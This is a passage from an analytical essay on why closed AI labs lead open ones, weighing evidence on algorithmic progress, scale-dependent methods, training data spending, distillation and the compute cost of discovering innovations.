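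GPT-5 therefore shows that a new method can beat a larger final run, but it is weak evidence that a lab can keep such a method to itself for long. DeepSeek had published a recipe for reasoning seven months before GPT-5 came out, and by then Google, Anthropic and xAI all had reasoning models of their own. A regression that included these models would probably attribute most of the gain to progress shared across labs.

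## Experiments on whether better algorithms need scale to pay off

In their regression, Mertens and colleagues assumed that a company's skill is worth the same multiple of compute in a small model as in a large one. If some methods give larger gains in larger training runs, that assumption is wrong, and a lab with more chips benefits more from the same published method. Researchers can test this by training models of several sizes with and without a method. The results also affect how to interpret older estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

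### How Ho and colleagues arrived at 22,000

The best-known of those estimates is that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models on three standard collections of text. They measured each model's loss, which here means its error in predicting the next token. They started from a known formula for how loss falls with the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and let both count for more as the years pass:

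loss = A / (*N* × e^(*at*))^α + B / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^β

Here *t* is the date in years, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters and amount of data. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold gain by extending that trend from 2014 to 2023, though others often quote it as the gain since 2012. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so algorithms supplied a little over a third of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. No comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They warned that they had ignored methods whose value depends on scale. Versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well.

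### Why researchers now doubt the estimate

The formula treats all labs as having the same algorithms in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) pointed out that this distorts the result if labs choose how much data to use based on how good their algorithms are. The formula overstates progress if labs with better algorithms use less data because they are already ahead, and understates it if they use more. In his simulations, where true progress was 45 per cent a year, the formula gave 93 per cent in the first case and 16.5 per cent in the second.

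Whitfill also found a hint that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. When researchers train models of different sizes with one fixed recipe, they get an exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would be only threefold. Whitfill called this a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data. Threefold is probably too low, because experiments on small models have since directly measured a gain of nearly eightfold.

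The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 per cent.

Anson Ho has since set out many of these problems himself in an essay for Epoch AI. His current best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would mean DeepSeek's V3 uses compute about a million times more efficiently than OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He finds that hard to believe because the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data explains part of the measured progress, and methods that work better at larger scale explain another part.

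Steve Byrnes gives an example of the second effect in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Before the Transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and make no other algorithmic changes until 2025, and that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's. Ho's method would then record an extra factor of ten in algorithmic progress, even though no algorithm had improved in those seven years.

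Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. That figure excludes better data, reinforcement learning and longer inputs, and he says he has never trained a language model. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show that costs can fall a lot without a large gain in algorithms.

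### Taking out one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text, then swapped one modern component for an older one and trained it again. They measured the modern component's value by the extra compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

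The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps signals inside the network at a steady size) from after each layer to before it. Replacing an older training algorithm with a newer one, AdamW, gave 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave 1.17. The learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

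These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four of the components reverted to their 2017 versions. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33 times. With the switch from LSTM to Transformer included, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain 7.9 times. They attribute this to an old part doing more damage in a modern system than in the old one, where the other parts suited it.

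The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When the team compared individual training runs instead, they got 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

The more the gains from a lab's secret methods overlap, the less those methods are worth together. Amodei wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that labs regularly find methods worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10. Ten methods worth 1.2 times each would together be worth 6.2 times the compute if they did not overlap, about 4.2 times if they overlapped as little as the individual runs suggest, and only about 1.5 times if they overlapped as much as the fitted curves suggest. The earlier estimate that ten secrets saving 10 per cent each would amount to nearly five months of lead is therefore an upper limit.

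### Transformers and LSTMs as compute grows

To find out which gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can remove that part of the error. What remained followed a simple curve for each design, where *C* is training compute:

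Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that a Transformer trained with compute *C* matches an LSTM trained with an amount proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, is therefore proportional to *C*^0.39 and grows 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The team measured an advantage of 7.9 at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 at a remaining loss of 2.5, and extrapolated an advantage of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

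The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the newer components gave about the same gain at every size tested. But even that small difference, if it persisted, would nearly double the components' gain by the compute levels of 2023.

The team found a second scale-dependent change by calculation. A developer can spend extra compute on a bigger model or on more text. In 2020 OpenAI recommended putting most of it into a bigger model, but in 2022 DeepMind showed that the model and the data should grow at about the same rate. Correcting the balance helps little at small scale, but the benefit grows with scale.

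Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is what the trend for notable models gives for 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | Yes, measured in small models |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% | Yes, by calculation |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% | The team assumes not |
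| All together | 3,360 | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total, which is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small improvements or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. They estimate that for a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade's progress was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that chips gained over ten years under Moore's law.

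### The rate of progress depends on the starting point

If a gain grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while their gain over an ordinary Transformer without experts stays at a factor of 2.

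For example, a model 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM in one year would be followed by one 1,630 times as efficient, and then by one 2,660 times as efficient. Each would be exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same date. The developers would only have bought more compute in those years.

To explain why closed labs lead, algorithmic progress is best measured from a current Transformer, because the leaders and their followers all use one. A rate measured from LSTMs includes the gain from switching to Transformers, which every serious developer already has. Faster estimates from recent benchmark scores, such as sixfold a year, avoid this problem because nearly all the models behind them are Transformers. That progress must have come from something other than the switch, such as better data or reasoning training.

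### Other methods that may need a large run

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known methods by whether they need large compute. They classed the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as needing it. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention stores less information about each token. They classed layer normalisation, rotary position encoding (the method worth 1.44 in the MIT tests) and FlashAttention as not needing it. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as standard attention, but in an order that suits the chip's memory.

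The researchers tested five of the methods by adding them to a copy of GPT-2 in two sizes and training each version for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
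| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as confirming their classification, since both methods did better in the larger model. But neither method helped at either size, so the experiment only shows that they did less harm in the larger one. Gains from the methods classified as independent of scale fell by almost half. If that continued, these methods would help small developers more than large ones. The experiment can't settle either point, because it compared only two sizes and used far fewer steps than the roughly 600,000 that full training takes.

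Other evidence shows gains that shrink as scale increases. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that keeping only the best tenth of a set of captioned images worked well in short training runs but lost its advantage in long ones. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Mixture of experts, by contrast, seems to help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant gain of 2 from the literature because they couldn't test the method well in tiny models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage over ordinary models grows with compute, and predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts at a time. DeepSeek's V3 uses the same share, 8 of 256. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 7 to 11, but the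 11 comes from comparing the chip hours used to train V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so it also includes DeepSeek's other improvements.

### Whether bigger labs really gain more

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones. Their measurements support this within the range they tested, but applying it to larger scales requires extrapolating two curves far beyond the data. They trained their final models in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100. Their LSTM runs each used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. GPT-4's estimated training compute is about 1,600 times that figure.

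Small errors in the exponents change the total greatly over that distance. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent cut the total from 3,360 to 485, and widening it by 25 per cent raised the total to 35,860. An earlier version of the study, which MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* summarises, extrapolated to 2025 instead of 2023 and reached more than 20,000. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every variant, so the broad finding is more robust than the totals.

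The LSTM's exponent is the less reliable of the two. The team searched for good learning rates in the same way for both designs and checked that one LSTM layer did better than two. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The team points out that an older training algorithm looked much worse than its successor until others found the right settings for it. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve and so a smaller disadvantage at scale. Sanderson and colleagues provide some outside support for a large gap, though, calculating a 20- to 50-fold advantage for the Transformer from the original 2017 translation results. That is somewhat below the 77-fold advantage the MIT team extrapolates.

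The study also stops in 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen methods in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that the MIT team hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, the training algorithm Muon, gives a gain of about 2x. A member of the team replied that these methods were outside the study's scope because the team was trying to explain Ho's estimate for earlier years.

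Reinforcement learning is the most important omission from these experiments for today's models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that scale matters there because a model learns from its successes, and one too weak to succeed has little to learn from. Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones, but it found no measurement of how the gain changes with compute.

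A large lab also has to adopt an idea before its scale can help. Meta, for example, chose not to use a mixture of experts for Llama 3.1. But Forethought argues that scale makes such ideas easier to recognise. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin that any lab with a large cluster would notice. A lab that can run only small experiments may see no benefit and drop the idea, so scale may also affect the cost of finding a method.

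A leader can gain more from an idea than a follower does without increasing its lead in time. Suppose a leader and a follower with a tenth of its compute both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The follower's remaining loss rises from 17 per cent above the leader's to 24 per cent above it. But the follower still needs a tenfold increase in compute to reach the leader's present level. If its compute grows at the same rate as before, its lag in months stays the same even though the performance gap has widened.

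### Why the two contributions don't add up

When a method's value depends on compute, there is no single way to divide a lead between the method and compute. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and a secret method that would multiply effective compute by 3 at the follower's scale. If the method scales as the Transformer does, that multiplier would be 2.4 times as large at the leader's scale, or 7.3. The table gives effective compute, counting the follower's run with the old method as 1.

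| | Follower's compute | Leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 10 |
| New method | 3 | 73 |

The leader is 73 times ahead. An analyst who counts compute first credits it with a factor of 10 and the method with the remaining 7.3, so compute explains 54 per cent of the lead in logarithms. Counting the method first credits it with a factor of 3 and compute with 24, which raises compute's share to 74 per cent. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which averages the two orders and gives 64 per cent. That average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show what would happen if the leader lost either advantage. Losing the method would cut its lead by a factor of 7.3, and losing the extra compute would cut it by a factor of 24. Those factors multiply to 179, far more than 73.

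Efficiency gains that depend on scale also affect the lag formula. The ten-month lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is based on Ho's estimate that efficiency grows threefold a year. If much of that growth is the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, that part doesn't help a follower that already uses Transformers. If efficiency instead grows 30 per cent a year, Byrnes's figure for the core algorithm, effective compute grows only 6.5-fold a year, and the same follower should trail by about 15 months.

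Evaluators have measured lags of two to ten months. A tenfold shortage of compute would produce a lag of eight months only if everything other than compute improved about sixfold a year. Core algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year, so most of that improvement would have to come from better data, reinforcement learning and copied answers.

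## Training data as the undisclosed ingredient

If core algorithms improve by only about 30 per cent a year, most progress has to come from elsewhere, and training data is the obvious candidate. Developers also hide it more consistently than anything else. Even DeepSeek, which published V3's weights and training methods, did not release the data. A researcher who changes jobs can describe a filtering method to a new employer but can't lawfully bring the filtered text. Data may therefore stay secret longer than network designs.

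Epoch AI says the best argument that data explains recent progress comes from Beren Millidge, who points out that labs have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale do. But some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast progress, so data may not explain all of it.

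James Betker, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote in June 2023 that models trained on the same dataset for long enough converge to the same point, whatever their architecture or settings. Scale still matters under this claim, because a model needs enough parameters and training time to converge. *The Salience of Data*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes Betker alongside Jack Morris, who argues that each breakthrough in AI opened up a new source of data. Morris says the Transformer let models learn from the internet, and reasoning training let them learn from programs that check answers.

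### Old recipes on new data, and new recipes on old

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, compared the two contributions in an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. They took seven published model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. A recipe covers the network's design, the training algorithm and settings such as the learning rate.

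They also took seven public text collections. The oldest, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and comes from filtering the whole web with much more sophisticated techniques, such as training a small model to predict which pages will improve performance.

Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of data and recipes, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best use of the compute. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't compare them by loss, because some texts are easier to predict than others. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

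These gains overlap. If they multiplied, switching from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions would cut the compute needed by a factor of 44. But Patel and Han measured the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Crediting data with its full factor of 12 leaves a factor of 1.25 for recipes, while crediting recipes with their full 3.7 leaves about 4 for data. Data's share of the joint gain is therefore between half and nine-tenths on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han call the two contributions mostly independent, but they are describing test scores, where adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88 per cent of the variation across the grid.

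Their models were also tiny. V3's training on text took more than 300,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, and they think the balance could change with size. Much research on recipes went into making large runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so they gain little from the solutions.

Better data, on the other hand, may help small models most. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Developers also train frontier models on up to 100 times as many tokens as would use training compute most efficiently, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. A strictly filtered collection would run out, and the model would have to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han say this works worse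 than training on more text of lower average quality. The earlier finding that strict filtering of captioned images lost its advantage in long runs supports their claim.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such text helps little with easy questions in everyday English, and expect that different data would do better on coding tests. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, so they consider the gains from recipes less certain than the error bars suggest.

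A bigger limitation for the dispute over closed labs is that every recipe and collection in the experiment is public. Any lab can download UltraFineWeb, so the 12-fold gain doesn't measure the closed labs' advantage, though the experiment does allow a rough guess at it. The public collections improved 1.51-fold a year, so a closed lab whose selection of web text is a year ahead of the best public one would have an advantage of about 1.5-fold in compute. That is just under two months of lead if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A two-year head start would give a lead of less than four months.

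### What labs add after pretraining

Patel and Han studied only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and they acknowledge that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, labs need data that they can't simply scrape from the web.

Paid experts write worked examples, explain their reasoning and draw up the guides that labs use to grade a model's answers. A model can learn by trial and error only if it sometimes succeeds. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Patel argues that labs need experts' examples in every field to give the model a chance of success. Data companies advertise very specific jobs, such as turning old documents into polished Word files or, for lawyers, writing realistic reviews of mergers. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of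 experts.

A firm has little reason to give an AI lab the records that would help automate its business. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, labs get around this by hiring former employees of such firms, who know how the work is done. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI labs, pays these experts up to $200 an hour.

Reinforcement-learning environments give models tasks to practice on. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost. If the model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 per training run. Using it in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize concludes that labs should pay well for good tasks, because bad ones waste compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits from that conclusion, and its estimate depends on the number of attempts.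 With the 16 per question that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the total would be $600. An environment is still of little use to a developer that can't afford to run it thousands of times.

Users supply a record of what people really ask for and which answers they keep. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that carefully selected user data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, train competitive models without a lab's resources. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

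### The bill for data beside the bill for compute

There are no good statistics on how much labs spend on data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and insiders that spending exceeded $10 billion that year, mostly by about five companies. Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by MBI Deep Dives, puts spending across all data vendors at about $7 billion a year, not counting the labs' own efforts.

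Data vendors' revenues offer a partial check. Mercor's chief executive claimed $250 million of gross sales in the company's latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). An earlier and probably firmer figure, for first-half revenue, comes from a financial document that The Information obtained, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026). Mercor's competitor Handshake has also grown quickly, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

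Anthropic's IPO filing gives a much better figure for compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses it to estimate how much went to training and research, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) adds the third quarter.

| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all compute, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Tom's Hardware |
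| Of which training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion (estimate) | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all compute, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI |
| All data vendors, per year | About $7 billion | DePue, in MBI Deep Dives |
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million, 91% of it from model developers | 茄子 |
| Mercor's gross sales, latest month, November 2026 | $250 million (company's claim) | NDTV |
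| Handshake's gross revenue from AI training, annualised | Nearly $1 billion | Hornstein and Weinberg |

By DePue's figure, the whole industry pays data vendors less in a year than Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that frontier labs spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. At that ratio, Anthropic's data would have cost $450 million to $900 million in the first half of 2026. That is consistent with a 2025 report in The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

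Greenblatt took the ratio as evidence that compute drives progress more than expert data does. Patel replied that oil is about 1.5 per cent of GDP but the economy would stop without it. The small share of spending suggests that slightly more data would add little, but it doesn't show how much a lab would lose without any. Whether data explains the closed labs' lead depends on how much less of it followers have. Meta or Amazon could afford to spend a billion dollars a year on data, but Zhipu or MiniMax probably couldn't.

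### Whether copied data explains fast catch-up

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. In his June essay, Patel attributes this small gap to data, which he argues drives most progress and which followers can distil by collecting a closed model's answers. They can't learn training tricks, settings or small improvements to a network's design that way. If those had driven most of the progress, he writes, catching up would be harder than it has been.

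The short lag between closed labs and their followers suggests that the lead comes from data rather than methods only if training tricks are hard to copy, and many have not been. DeepSeek built V3 mostly from published methods and worked out reasoning training without OpenAI's recipe. Followers would catch up quickly if the lead came from tricks that leaked, just as they would if it came from data they could distil from the leading models.

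Distillation also transfers mathematical skill much better than scientific knowledge, as the Qwen models trained on R1's answers showed. Replacing pretraining text with a closed model's answers would be expensive for a follower. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Buying that many at the $15 per million that Mechanize assumes would cost $222 million, about 40 times the $5.3 million that V3's pretraining cost. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that models trained on purely synthetic data often do worse than models trained on a mixture that includes human writing.

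Patel and Han's experiment doesn't fill this gap in the June argument. The 12-fold gain they measured came from selecting better web pages. A follower can get that gain by downloading a public collection or building a filter, and it wouldn't learn a closed lab's filter from the answers of that lab's model.

Greenblatt disagrees with Patel about why environments have improved since 2024. He thinks labs now know better which environments to build and how to structure them, and use huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He says models would not be much worse without the last two doublings of expert data. He also expects that today's training methods, with internet data and a few experts, would do quite well compared with 2024's methods and a great many experts.

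Patel answered that making GPT-3.5 good at coding in 2022 without human experts would have been very difficult. He and Greenblatt could both be right if the first experts mattered a great deal and the most recent ones much less. Neither man works at a closed lab, and Greenblatt offered his view as an impression. If Greenblatt is right, closed labs have a valuable undisclosed method for choosing and designing practice tasks, which rivals can't learn just by collecting answers.

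Distillation also can't replace a follower's own reinforcement learning, as Lambert argued. A closed model's answers don't come with the environment, the program that scored the attempts or the failed attempts, so the follower has to build or buy its own environments and pay for its own attempts. Greenblatt thinks current systems are good at building environments, so a closed model can help with that part. Distillation therefore probably saves a follower more expert labour than compute.

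The saving may shrink as models improve. Forethought examined whether a shortage of data would stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, and distinguished between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage of different skills. So far, labs have raised quality mainly by filtering out bad text and paying skilled people. Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data available from people and the things they have built.

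A lab that wants better training data than experts can write has to generate it, for example by letting a model think for longer or by having it practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A follower can match data up to the expert level by paying similar experts or copying answers, but better data takes compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should find it harder to keep up. Forethought admits that the effect may be small, because data in many fields is already close to the expert level and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

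### What money buys, what labs know and what users bring

The table applies the earlier test, whether a rival could close the gap by spending money, to each kind of data.

| Data | What a rival needs to match it | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Selected web text | The skill to choose among pages that anyone can collect | Method |
| Experts' examples and marking | A contract with the same vendors | Scale |
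| Ready-made environments | The purchase price and the compute to run them | Scale |
| Knowing which environments to build | Experience, or staff who have it | Method |
| Records of what users do | A popular product, or a company that has one | Neither |

Greenblatt argued for the first row, saying the improvement in web collections since OpenWebText is better described as algorithmic. It came mostly from learning which text is useful and from laborious filtering, and researchers can study both with some chips and no paid experts. Shuchao Bi, who worked at OpenAI before joining Meta, made a similar point in a talk described in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*. He said raw data is unlikely to be the best mixture for a model to learn from, so a lab can gain by changing the mixture. Much of the 12-fold gain therefore comes from know-how that a rival with enough research compute could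 rediscover.

Expert data is easier to classify. Mercor says it works for every frontier lab, and its customers include start-ups such as Thinking Machines. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its customers are mainly buying skilled people's time. A shared supplier also gives rivals and thieves one place to look for several labs' data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argued that the US advantage in specialised data was rapidly vanishing.

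User data is the hardest kind of training data for a follower to obtain, but it explains less of the closed labs' existing lead than people often assume. MBI Deep Dives describes a cycle in coding, where more users give Anthropic more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. But Anthropic's coding product only became a great success in December 2025, so this cycle can't explain why closed labs were ahead before then.

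A lab can also get user data by buying a company that has it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, and some investors think Cursor's records of real coding work could help xAI overtake OpenAI in coding. Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX released together, was still six points behind Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, though one model isn't enough to tell how much Cursor's data helped. User data is also more likely to prolong a lead than to start one, because people choose a coding tool partly for the quality of its model.

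## What it costs to discover a better method

Labs learned which text to keep for training and which designs work by running experiments, which use compute. If a few chips are enough to find a good method, a small lab can find its own, and secrecy won't protect the leaders for long. If it takes a budget like OpenAI's, the leaders' methods are partly a result of their scale.

### What published innovations cost

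Barnett, whose study traced the origins of DeepSeek's methods, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train V3 on text. For each one, he went back to the original paper and worked out the total compute used to train all of its researchers' models, including comparison runs. Some authors gave him figures that their papers lacked. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need a lot of hardware for a short time.

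For example, Google's researchers trained all the models in the 2017 Transformer paper on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The training took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, about 1/80,000 of the compute DeepSeek later used to train V3 on text. The table converts some of Barnett's totals into today's prices, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Cost today |
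|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (training algorithm) | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $30 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $65 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $160 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,000 |
| DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $170,000 |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $250,000 |
| All 36 innovations | 2014–2024 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |

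Together, the published experiments behind all 36 took less than half the compute of V3's training on text.

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no compute to discover, because they do the same arithmetic faster and can be checked without training a whole model. But several of these nine need a large cluster. Researchers tested one of them, a way of splitting a model across chips, on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

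Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). The compute used in leading training runs grew about fivefold a year, so finding a method took less compute relative to training the best model. Researchers with faster hardware used more compute, so some of the growth probably reflects the hardware they had rather than the compute they needed.

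Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations a researcher could have developed with limited compute. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or hardware no faster than eight H100s. That result depends mostly on older methods. Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. All eight innovations dated 2024 took more, and seven took at least 30 times as much.

If the trend continues, Barnett expects a typical innovation in 2028 to take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $1.6 million at the same prices. A company like Zhipu could afford many innovations at that price, but most university groups couldn't afford one.

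### What the catalogue leaves out

Researchers rarely publish their failures, so Barnett could count only the experiments behind successful methods. If one idea in 20 works, finding a working method takes roughly 20 times the resources needed to test one idea. He also left out any earlier research a method built on and most of the later work of checking that it still helps in a larger model.

The catalogue omits innovations that closed labs kept private, and this omission matters most for explaining their lead. Those labs run the largest experiments, so their private methods may have cost far more to find. The catalogue also omits reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining.

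Barnett describes his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. With fewer chips, they could have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

### Cheap methods that worked at scale

A developer that uses a method in its final training run risks millions of dollars if the method doesn't work at that scale. Meta and DeepSeek both took that risk with AdamW and rotary position encoding, which also saved compute in the MIT team's tests on small models. FlashAttention was less risky because it doesn't change what attention computes.

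In a more recent case, Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in 2024, in a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Nobody could tell from the contest whether it would work in a model thousands of times larger. Moonshot had to adjust Muon for bigger runs, reported that it needed about half the compute of AdamW, and used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for V4. Outsiders found the method on a few chips, but showing that it worked at scale required companies with large clusters.

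Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute can make a lab more inventive, because it has more reason to try risky designs that save compute. A leading lab loses more money if an untested method ruins its final training run. But Epoch AI also notes that many of the most important advances, including the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. The Transformer needed only $65 of computing at today's prices, so Google's money probably mattered more there for hiring researchers than for buying chips.

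### Where the research budget goes

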